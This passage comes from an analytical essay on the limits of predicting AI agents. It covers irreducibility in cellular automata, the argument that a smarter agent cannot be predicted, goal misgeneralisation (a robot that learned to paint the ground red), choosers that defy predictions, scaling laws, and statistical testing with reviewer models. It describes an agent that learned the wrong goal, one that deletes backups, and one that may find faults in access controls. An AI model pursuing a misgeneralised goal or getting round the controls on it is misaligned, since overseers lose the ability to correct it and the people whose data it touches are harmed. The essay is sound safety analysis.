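But the improved network predicted each grid from the one before, which amounts to learning the rule and running it rather than using a shortcut. Guo and Liu also tested diffusion models that worked on all eight future grids at once. One of these got 42.2% of runs right on the Game of Life, a well-known automaton. With the same weights, it got 99.9% right when it had to finish each grid before starting the next.

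In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) tested more directly whether networks can skip steps. The automata were rows of 20 cells, with rules that depend on five neighbouring cells instead of the usual three. A transformer predicted 96% of cells correctly in the next row, but only 80% when it had to skip one row and below 75% when it had to skip two or three. In another version, the network predicted the next four rows together. It needed 2 layers to predict the first row accurately, at least 4 for the second, 7 for the third and 10 for the fourth.

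That would be expected if the network uses a few layers for each step of the automaton. But four steps are very few, and training may fail to find a shortcut even if one exists. Training the same network on rule 90 alone would help show whether it can learn anything like Lucas's theorem.

### Steps outside the model

An agent's behaviour can be hard to predict even if its model is easy to predict. Suppose someone gives the file-tidying agent this instruction: "Use today's log file as the starting row for rule 30, run it for a million steps, and delete the old backup if the centre cell is black." A forecaster can guess that the agent will write a short program, run it and act on the result. But the program must update about a trillion cells, and without a shortcut the forecaster would have to do similar work to learn whether the agent will delete the backup. None of those updates happen inside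 the language model, so even a complete understanding of its weights wouldn't reveal the result.

Ordinary tasks have the same structure. If an agent is supposed to delete the old version of a program once the new version passes its tests, whether it does so depends on the test results. Other agents add their own forward passes, and their replies become part of the text that the first agent reads. Human users also add steps that nobody can run in advance.

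A forecaster can avoid some of this work by checking the current state of the world before each prediction. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about predicting video. If a model keeps track of every object, the next frame is easy to compute, but if it loses track of one, it has to replay everything since its last observation of that object. Likewise, someone with an up-to-date copy of the files can run the model once to predict the next token, while someone with last week's copy has to reconstruct everything that has changed since.

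The surroundings can also make an agent more predictable, for example if it has read-only access to the backups.

### Which cases are irreducible

| Process | Is it irreducible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Unsupported | The number of layers is fixed, and the computation is in TC⁰ |
| Chain of thought in a specially constructed transformer | Proved that no general method is much faster than the machine it imitates; the stricter definition of Zwirn and Delahaye remains unproved | The transformer can imitate a universal machine |
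| Chain of thought in a trained model | Plausible for tasks such as running rule 30; unsupported as a claim about all its answers | Some tasks seem to need every step, while others need only one pass |
| An agent that can run any program and act on the result | Proved that no general shortcut covers every instruction | The instruction can contain any program |
| An agent doing everyday work | Plausible for exact behaviour in some tasks; unsupported in general | It depends on the tools, the other participants and what the forecaster wants to know |

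## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

If a process has no shortcut, even the most intelligent predictor has to do about as much work as the process does. Another argument that AI is unpredictable depends on how intelligent the predictor is. According to this argument, people can't predict a system more intelligent than they are, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent as the system.

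The argument from computational irreducibility can hold without the argument from greater capability, and vice versa, though people often confuse the two. There may be no shortcut for predicting the cellular automaton Rule 30, which has no intelligence. Conversely, some chess programs use tables that give perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces. No unaided human plays those endings as well, but anyone with the same table can look up what the program will do.

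### Vinge's principle and Yampolskiy's proof

The idea is named after Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, quotes Vinge's account of submitting a story about superhuman intelligence to the editor John Campbell. The rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you always knew where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. The principle doesn't cover noughts and crosses, because people can learn to play it perfectly.

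Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that the person will mispredict some decisions. A weak chess player might predict 35 of a champion's 40 moves, because many moves are obvious, and still lose because of the other five. Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability fits this conclusion, since it requires only that people can't predict specific actions "precisely and consistently". He accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance and that people can typically predict a system's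 overall behaviour.

The step from 2 to 3 fails if the person has help. A commenter on Arbital's page points out that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second, a person would need more than 1,100 years to work through three minutes of its calculations. With a second Deep Blue, the person would need three minutes. Either way, the person could name the move without becoming a better chess player. Arbital's version of the principle therefore applies only to prediction "without machine aid", but AI developers can run a copy of the system as a test.

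Overseers may not need to predict an action if they can check it before it happens. This helps only where checking a solution is easier than finding one, as with fitting files onto a given number of backup disks. In chess, a weaker player may study a champion's queen sacrifice for an hour and still think it is a blunder. Yampolskiy quotes a description of agents that know facts people don't, and could win with strategies people wouldn't recognise as winning even if shown them in advance. An overseer of such an agent couldn't judge whether its plan was good, but might still notice that one of the commands deletes a backup.

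### Unknown moves and a predictable result

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, explains how someone who cannot predict a chess champion's moves can still predict that the champion will win. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and by his own account a very weak chess player, imagines assigning a probability to each move Garry Kasparov might make in any position. He then imagines a computer that plays chess by choosing its moves at random according to those probabilities.

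On every turn, Yudkowsky's forecast of the computer's move is the same as his forecast of Kasparov's, yet he would expect to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov.

The difference lies in what an unexpected move reveals. If the computer makes a move to which Yudkowsky gave a 1% chance, the draw has probably landed on a bad move. If Kasparov makes the same move, he must have judged it better than the moves that Yudkowsky thought more likely, so it is probably stronger than it looks. Arbital expresses this with the agent's own estimate of its chance of winning. Writing V(x) for that estimate after move x, and ignoring ties, an agent that chooses z must have found that

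V(z) > V(x) for every other legal move x.

A random draw carries no such information, so a forecaster can be equally unsure about two players' next moves and still expect one to win and the other to lose.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) has an everyday example. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you'll arrive. This requires you to know three things about your friend:

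- they want to get you to the airport;
- they can plan and drive well enough to do it;
- they know the city.

Commenters on the essay objected that this is unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on without knowing the weather and how many people will be in the room. This is a good objection to treating the effect as special to intelligence, and it also helps explain the effect. The thermostat and the driver each adjust their actions to reach the same result in different circumstances, so a forecaster who knows their target can predict the outcome without knowing the circumstances.

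### When the agent's goal is uncertain

For safety, outcome prediction is most useful when people know what the agent is aiming at. Yudkowsky notes in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers could tell it was trying to win from the way it searched through possible games, without knowing its future moves. Nobody writes a goal directly into a language model. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs score well, and what the model will aim at in new situations remains uncertain.

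Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, illustrate the problem with a robot that people train to find a red square in a labyrinth. Once it is good at this, they release it and give it access to red paint, and it starts painting the ground red because it had learned to prefer red ground. Finding the square and having red ground led to the same behaviour throughout training, so testing the robot in more labyrinths of the same kind would not have revealed which goal it had learned, though a test with red paint might have. This can happen even if the robot is no more intelligent than its trainers.

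The essay uses the robot to answer people who think knowing a system's goals is enough to predict its behaviour. It considers three accounts of what a goal is. If a goal is a summary of what the system tends to do, the essay argues, predicting behaviour from it is circular. If the system learned the goal, nobody can be sure what it learned. If engineers had built the goal in directly, knowing it would solve the problem, but the essay treats this as a technological fantasy for the systems that matter.

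It isn't circular to infer an agent's goal from its past behaviour and use that goal to predict what it will do, because past behaviour can be evidence about future behaviour. According to Arbital, if the results of an agent's past actions have a short description, that result may be its goal, and one can expect similar results later. The inference can go wrong, as it did with the robot.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the file-tidying agent has learned to free as much disk space as possible, instead of tidying as its users intended. The table compares a weak agent with a very capable one, using invented figures:

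| | Weak agent | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deleting the backup if it has the intended goal | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of deleting the backup if it has the wrong goal | 10% | 99% |
| Overall chance of deleting the backup | 5.3% | 5.0% |

The capable agent poses about the same overall risk as the weak one, but the risk comes from a different source. About 90% of the weak agent's risk comes from accidents, while 98% of the capable agent's risk comes from the possibility that it has the wrong goal. Knowing that an agent is very capable makes it easier to predict that it will achieve its goal, but this is reassuring only to someone who is already confident about what that goal is.

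Some predictions don't depend on the agent's goal. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't foresee everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. This prediction is reliable because the program has no means of doing so. Predicting that the program won't give up its queen is riskier, because it relies on the novice's judgement of which moves are good. Likewise, "the agent can't delete the backup, because it has read-only access" is a better basis for a forecast than "the agent won't delete the backup, because that would be a silly way to tidy up". The first forecast still depends on the access controls working, and a more capable agent may be better at finding faults in them.

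### The argument that intelligence defeats prediction

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than aligning them, and may be insoluble. To know that a system is aligned with human values, one has to know something about what it will do. They don't ask for a prediction of every action, only of whether the outcome will fall within some acceptable set. Their argument that even this may be impossible goes:

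1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If a safety-prediction procedure existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could apply it to itself. It would then know in advance the results of any deliberation that affects whether it acts safely.
3. So there can be no such procedure.

The first premise is close to computational irreducibility. The result of deliberation depends on weighing the reasons, and the paper claims that this process can't be shortened. It defends the premise as intuitively plausible but offers no proof.

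The argument is plausible for the exact result of deliberation, but not for every property of the result. A chess program that considers only legal moves is certain to choose a legal one, and it could establish this about itself before examining any position. A safety procedure needs to establish general properties of this kind. The argument is stronger for an agent with such wide powers that only its own reasoning prevents it from doing serious harm.

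Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also assume that a safety procedure must be simpler than the system it judges. They accept that an outside observer who knew enough about someone's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille, though with much more computation than the person needs to decide. They doubt this would help with AI, because a predictor that complex might itself be an intelligent system whose behaviour needs to be predicted. However, a predictor can need a great deal of computation without having goals or any power to act.

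They concede that their argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions. People can be fairly confident, without thinking it through, that they won't have ice cream with dinner. But because the stakes are so high, they want predictions about advanced AI to come with provable margins of error, and they see another obstacle in the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. As they describe it, anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system, so a controller for an advanced AI would be about as complex and as dangerous as the AI. The thermostat is a reason to doubt this use of the theorem, because it controls a room's temperature well enough without containing anything like a copy of the room and the people in it.

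A related argument is that more intelligent agents have better models of the world, so a predictor with a worse model can't work out what they will do. That may be true of exact actions, but a passenger on the way to the airport can have a much worse model of the city than the driver and still correctly predict that they will arrive there. The predictor needs to know only the parts of the agent's model that affect the outcome being predicted.

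Another reply to the whole argument is that nobody could ever guarantee the safety of advanced AI, so showing that a guarantee is impossible changes little for people who were already relying on probabilities. To conclude that an unpredictable system is unsafe, one must also show that harmful outcomes make up a large share of what it might bring about. Many people believe this about superintelligence, but it doesn't follow from the difficulty of prediction.

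### Agents that defy predictions

A prediction can also fail because the agent learns of it and does the opposite. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that this makes some choices unpredictable in principle. He imagines a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, has all the predictor's information, and can calculate whatever follows from it before choosing. If the information implied that the chooser would pick option A, the chooser would work this out and pick something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

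The chooser can defy a prediction even if the predictor keeps it secret, because the chooser can reproduce it. The chooser can also be a computer, since Scriven notes that the desire to defy predictions is easy to program into one.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise, which is that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Suppose each has to simulate the other. If p and a are the numbers of steps available to the predictor and the chooser, and c is the extra work that a simulation takes, the two requirements might be

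p ≥ a + c and a ≥ p + c.

The two inequalities can't both hold if c is greater than zero, because adding them gives 0 ≥ 2c. For every predictor there could be a chooser with enough computing power to escape it, but it doesn't follow that any one chooser can escape every predictor, since for every chooser there could also be a predictor with enough computing power to succeed. Pérez-Acle's programs have the same limitation, because each is built to defeat one particular safety checker.

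Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, consider a prediction that the chooser actually sees. The predictor must write down P, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time before the chooser's action A. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the chooser always makes A = not-P, so the predictor would need

P = not-P,

which has no solution. Lewis and Richardson's objection doesn't help here, because reading a prediction takes almost no calculation. It still applies to secret predictions, which the chooser has to work out. A predictor with more computing power, or with data that the chooser lacks, can stay ahead.

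An action can be entirely predictable even when the prediction is announced. If the predictor always writes 0 when it can't find a consistent answer, an outside observer who keeps quiet can correctly predict that the chooser will pick 1. The predictor knows this too, as Rummens and Cuypers point out, but it can't announce the right answer without making it wrong.

Most ways of reacting to a prediction still leave a correct prediction to announce. With two options, 0 and 1, an agent's action can depend on the announced prediction in four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as the prediction, or the opposite. Only the last leaves no correct prediction. With n options there are nⁿ possible ways, and the fraction that leave no correct prediction is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is always below 37%. Rummens and Cuypers call the solvable cases exceptional, but this count doesn't support that claim. How often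 real agents react in each way is an empirical question that the count doesn't settle.

Published forecasts about groups can also come true even when people react to them. Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon about election forecasts. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be 66% minus a fifth of whatever share the forecast gives, because some voters desert a favourite. A forecast of 55% is then exactly right, since 66 − 11 = 55. Scriven replies that the vote may jump suddenly when the forecast changes from defeat to victory. If the candidate would get 52% after a forecast of defeat and 48% after a forecast of victory, no published forecast can name the right winner, though a secret one could.

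A prediction can be hard to keep secret once somebody acts on it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a very bad record. The driver can infer what the agent expects, and may prove the agent wrong by driving more carefully. An AI agent that loses access to the backups might likewise infer that somebody expected it to delete them, but it could no longer do so.

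## Predicting broad features instead of exact behaviour

A passenger who can't predict any of the driver's turns can still predict arriving at the airport, because the driver is trying to get there. Broad features can also be predictable in systems without goals. Engineers, for example, predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Cellular automata are simple enough for researchers to show exactly when broad features can be predicted, even if there is no shortcut to predicting the details.

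### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to replace each of the 256 elementary cellular automata with another automaton that follows only its broad features. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a function P to turn each block into one new cell, which loses some detail. They then looked for a rule B that the new cells obey. If A is the original rule and a is a starting row, the condition is

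P(Aᴺᵗ(a)) = Bᵗ(P(a)) for every a and every t.

Running A for Nt steps and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then running B for t steps. If this holds, anyone who wants only the coarse result can run B instead of A.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's main example is rule 146, which turns a cell black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 means black. The pattern looks random, although nobody has proved that the rule is irreducible. They grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then obey rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

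One can check this by hand. If three adjacent cells are black and the five cells above them are a, b, c, d and e, then abc, bcd and cde must each be 111, 100 or 001. If abc is 100, d must be 1, but then cde starts with 01, which isn't allowed. If abc is 001, bcd starts with 01, which isn't allowed either. So abc is 111, which forces d and e to be 1. Three adjacent black cells can therefore come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

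Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a cell is black after t steps exactly when it and the t cells on each side started black. To find out whether a given block is solid black after 3,000 steps of rule 146, one only has to check whether 2,001 starting blocks are all black.

The details that P discards can strongly affect the exact future. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed one small piece of a starting row for rule 146. The difference between the two runs grew without limit, but their coarse versions stayed identical because the original and changed blocks both counted as 0. The coarse version may also contain very little information. From a random start, the chance that a given block is solid black after 30 steps is 1 in 2⁶³, so the coarse row is almost certainly white there even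 though the detailed pattern continues.

Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, has a more informative coarse version. Black cells are cars, and each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and recording whether each pair holds zero, one or two cars gives an automaton with three colours. This automaton shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but not individual cars.

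Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of these that swap left and right or black and white. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow searched for every way of reducing one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found none for the same 16 rules, but nobody has proved that none exists. Failure to find a coarse-graining isn't a reliable sign of irreducibility, since rule 154 belongs to the class of rules with simple periodic or nested behaviour. The method also requires a coarse version that is exactly right for every starting row, so it excludes statistical predictions, such as that about half the cells in rule 30's centre column will be black.

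Rule 110 is universal, so it has no general shortcut, yet it can be reduced to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. The reduction works because rule 110 never produces the block 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If each coarse cell represents a block of five cells and is black only when that block is 01010, every coarse cell is white after the first step and stays white. Song and Grochow point out that any reduction to rule 0 amounts to finding a block that never occurs. This coarse version is perfectly predictable. It is useless for finding the result of a calculation that rule 110 is carrying out, but it would be very useful to someone whose only concern was that 01010 should never appear.

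### Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument

Tabatabaei Ghomi draws on these results to argue that irreducibility does not make a process unpredictable in the ordinary sense:

1. However one makes irreducibility precise, it rules out only predictions that cover all cases, extend over infinite time or are perfectly precise.
2. Prediction comes in degrees, and even the best scientific predictions fall short of these standards.
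3. So people may be able to predict an irreducible process well enough for every scientific and practical purpose.

Different readings of Wolfram's idea support step 1. If irreducibility is a form of the halting problem, no single program can predict every case correctly, but several programs might each handle a large class of cases. If it concerns how running times grow, as Zwirn and Delahaye define it, one program may still be faster than another on a particular finite run. If it means that exact prediction is NP-hard, approximate answers may still be quick to find.

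To show that prediction comes in degrees, Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. For each possible outcome, one takes the probability the forecaster gave it, subtracts 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, averaged over all forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose it rains on ten days in a row and two forecasters each get six days right. One is always 60% confident and scores 0.48, while the other is always 90% confident and scores 0.66. The overconfident forecaster does worse than someone who knows nothing about the weather and says 50% every day, who would score 0.5.

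The conclusion is right, but step 1 is overstated in several places. The phrase "infinite time" makes the limit on running time sound less important than it is. In one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's examples, bacteria double each generation, and a program counts them by adding them one at a time. This program is faster than a clumsily written doubling program for up to ten generations. But by generation 20 it needs more than a million additions, while the doubling program's work has about doubled since generation 10.

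The claim about approximation is true of many NP-hard problems but not all. Tabatabaei Ghomi mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n towns. If the distances can be any numbers, even a trip within 100 times the shortest can be hard to find. Suppose some pairs of towns are joined by a road of length 1 and every other pair is 1,000n apart. If there is a round trip that uses only roads, its length is n, and any trip within 100 times that length must also use only roads. A fast approximate method could therefore be used to tell whether a roads-only trip exists, which is an NP-hard question.

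Approximation also requires that an answer can be nearly right. A forecast of 14.5°C is close if the temperature turns out to be 14°C, but an agent either deletes a backup or doesn't. A forecaster can give a probability instead, but the theory of approximate solutions does not show how to find a good one.

Some coarse-grainings remove irreducibility, but not all do, contrary to Tabatabaei Ghomi's claim that irreducibility, however one defines it, disappears under coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld merged two of rule 110's 64 possible six-cell blocks without losing anything that affects its long-term behaviour, and the resulting 63-colour automaton is as complex as the original. Rule 30 has no known coarse-graining at all.

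As for step 2, scientists can usually do without predictions that cover all cases, but someone who asks whether any input would make an agent delete a backup needs one that does. An attacker can search for an input on which a generally accurate forecast fails. The argument removes an obstacle to predicting AI systems, but people still have to find broad features that are both predictable and important.

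### Scaling laws for training loss

The most accurate broad forecasts of language models are about their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token in a sample of text, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next and calculates −ln p. The loss is the average of these values. A scaling law describes how it falls as developers use more computation for training. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives this form:

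L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α).

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate L∞, A and α from small training runs.

Suppose small runs give a floor of 1.8, with A = 614 and α = 0.1505 (invented figures). Every hundredfold increase in computation then halves the gap between the loss and the floor:

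| Operations | Gap above the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 10²² | 0.3 | 2.1 |

A developer who had trained models with up to 10²⁰ operations could forecast the loss at 10²² before paying for the larger run. As the loss falls from 2.4 to 2.1, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 9% to about 12%.

Some of these forecasts have been very accurate. The Marin team, which publishes its models openly, recorded a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights before training it. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less computation than the training run, according to the team's page for a smaller model in the same series, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports similar success with models of particle physics data. Its forecasts for five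 models were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most, and the models were trained with up to 113 times as much computation as the runs used to make the forecasts.

A model's loss is a clear case of a predictable broad feature in a process whose details may have no shortcut, since nobody knows how to find the final weights without training the model. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used smaller models to predict the losses of models with more than 4 billion weights, with an average error of 0.79% for one formula and 1.34% for another. These percentages make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because much of the loss is the floor, which scaling doesn't reduce. In the invented example, an error of 1.34% at 10²² operations would be 0.028, or about a tenth of the improvement over the previous row.

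The choice of formula can matter much more than this. For a family of models called Pythia, the same paper found that leaving out the floor produced an average error of 22% on a word-prediction test. Including it reduced the error to 5.9% for one version of the models and 10.2% for another. Predictions also become less certain the further they extrapolate, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* warns that changing the training method or data can change the curve itself.

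### From loss to abilities

A user wants to know what a model will be able to do, and this is harder to forecast than its loss. One reason is that many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, steady progress on single tokens looks like a sudden jump in the score:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
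|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported abilities that were missing in small models and appeared in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps could result from the choice of score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that using a different score removes some of the jumps but not others.

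Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting the smoother quantity first. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that below about 10²¹ operations, its models' test scores stayed near chance while the underlying probabilities improved steadily. Marin forecasts those probabilities from computation, then converts them into scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models.

Another reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a particular ability may depend on a small part of it. Two models can have the same loss even if one is better at code and the other at conversation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially in ability.

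Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell in only 18 of them, or 39%. In the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, rose and fell, showed no trend or worsened as loss fell. The trend also depended on details of the set-up. On a test of common sense, one group's results followed a clean curve, while another group's rose and fell. The groups' set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices.

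The 39% figure is about one simple type of curve, and more flexible methods do better. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of earlier training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, including the model's probabilities for individual tokens, the network forecasts the test scores for the rest. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves, even though the researchers had given the curves the true later losses.

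The network's average error varied widely between tasks. It was only 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for short passages. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, it was 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the average score of earlier models. In predicting which of two training set-ups would end up better, the network was right 76.6% of the time. The method needs a run that has already started, so it can't replace a forecast made before training.

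Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall scores on two large collections of tasks were fairly predictable from computation. But *Signal and Noise* (2025), which forecast the scores of a model with 13 billion weights on 30 tasks, found that some single tasks were easier to predict than averages over many. These included short-answer quizzes, whose scores fluctuated less towards the end of training. The paper suggests that such fluctuations set a lower limit on forecast error, since even a perfect trend line wouldn't show whether training will stop at a high or low point in the fluctuation.

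For safety, the highest score anyone could get from a model may matter more than its average score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates these upper limits from many models, including the effect of further training after the initial run. For a given amount of computation, the limits stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where they kept rising. A forecast of what a model can't do may therefore become wrong as people find better ways to use the same computation.

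### What a broad description has to distinguish

Safety may depend on a single rare event that barely affects an average. Suppose that one token in a million in the test text concerns deleting files, and that a change in training raises the loss on those tokens from 1 to 10. The overall loss rises by only 0.000009. Marin's error of 0.2%, applied to a loss of 2.1, would be more than 400 times larger, so even a loss forecast that accurate would not show the change.

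The Brier score has a similar weakness. If an agent deletes a backup in one job out of 1,000, a forecaster who always gives this a probability of zero scores 0.002, which looks almost perfect. One who always gives the correct probability of 0.1% scores 0.001998, which is only slightly better, although only the second forecast gives people a reason to keep another copy.

Forecasts of abilities don't solve this problem either. They can help show whether a model will be able to find and delete a backup, but predicting how often it will do so requires forecasts of misbehaviour rates. An average error of two percentage points would also be 20 times the 0.1% rate in this example.

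A broad description is useful for safety only if it still separates safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. If P(x) is the description of an exact behaviour x, and B is the set of unsafe behaviours, the test is:

if P(x) = P(y), then x and y are either both in B or both outside it.

The coarse-graining of rule 146 passes if the unsafe event is a solid black block, but fails if it is the block 101, which counts as 0, just as the harmless block 000 does. For the file-tidying agent, "the job is finished" fails because the agent can finish the job and also delete a backup. The number of files left fails too, since an agent that deletes a backup and leaves behind a temporary file ends with the same number as one that does neither. "The backup is unchanged" passes if damage to the backup is the only concern, but fails if sending a copy to a stranger would also be unsafe.

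A weaker test is enough for someone who can tolerate false alarms. The description may group some safe behaviour with unsafe behaviour, as long as people treat the whole group as unsafe. For example, "the agent deleted at least one file" covers every case where the agent deleted a backup, but also cases where it only deleted duplicates it was supposed to remove. If some unsafe behaviour also falls outside the description, a forecaster has to know what share of the behaviour is unsafe in each group, and have a reason to expect those shares to stay the same in the next model.

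A description that passes the test helps with prediction only if it also has a shortcut of its own, meaning a way to predict it with less work than the whole run takes. The question "does the agent delete the backup?" always separates the cases that matter here, and its answer is a single bit. But for the agent whose instructions made the deletion depend on a cell of rule 30, predicting that bit may take as much work as predicting the whole run.

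Nothing guarantees that such a description exists. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that many automata have several coarse-grainings, so people can choose the one that suits their interests, but only from those the rule allows. Developers of AI agents have more freedom because they can change the system until a useful description becomes predictable. If the storage software refuses every command to delete a backup, the agent's commands can't delete one, however complicated the rest of its behaviour is, just as rule 110 can't produce the block 01010.

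## Predicting by running the system: tests, samples and simulated deployment

Even when there is no shortcut for predicting a broad feature of a system's behaviour, developers can forecast how often it will occur by running copies of the system many times and counting. The number of runs they need doesn't depend on how complicated each run is. An agent that works for an hour takes longer to test than one that answers in a second, but if both fail equally often, a thousand independent runs of either will estimate the failure rate equally precisely.

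### What a clean record shows

Suppose the file-tidying agent does n test jobs without ever deleting a backup. If it has a probability p of deleting one in each job, and the jobs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So n clean runs show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died or suffered complications in their series of operations. It works well for n above 30.

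| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

After 3,000 clean runs, the agent could therefore still delete up to a million backups in a billion jobs, though the true number may be zero. To lower that limit to one deletion over the agent's whole period of use, testers would need to run about three times as many test jobs as real ones.

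Testers need fewer runs if they know where failures are likely. Suppose 1% of jobs mention a folder that doesn't exist, and the agent completes 3,000 such jobs without deleting a backup. It then deletes a backup in at most 0.1% of such jobs, so this kind of accident affects at most one job in 100,000 overall. Establishing that with ordinary jobs would have taken 300,000 runs. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest overrepresenting risky cases in the sample and then correcting for this. The other 99% of jobs still need their own tests.

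### Software that must almost never fail

For some systems even a million clean runs are far too few. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical requirement is a probability of failure of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. If a program only just meets that requirement, testers should expect to wait this long to see it fail once:

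| Copies running at the same time | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that a later industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, contains a similar warning about using statistical tests to demonstrate such high reliability.

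Engineers can try to shorten the wait by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

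Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Independence is also very hard to check in reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be hundreds of times more frequent than independence implies, but a hundred-year test would probably show none.

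The same caution applies when a second AI model reviews an agent's commands. If the agent proposes a harmful command once in 1,000 jobs and the reviewer misses one harmful command in 1,000, the expected rate is one accident in a million jobs only if the reviewer recognises this agent's mistakes as reliably as other harmful commands. That is doubtful if developers trained both models in similar ways.

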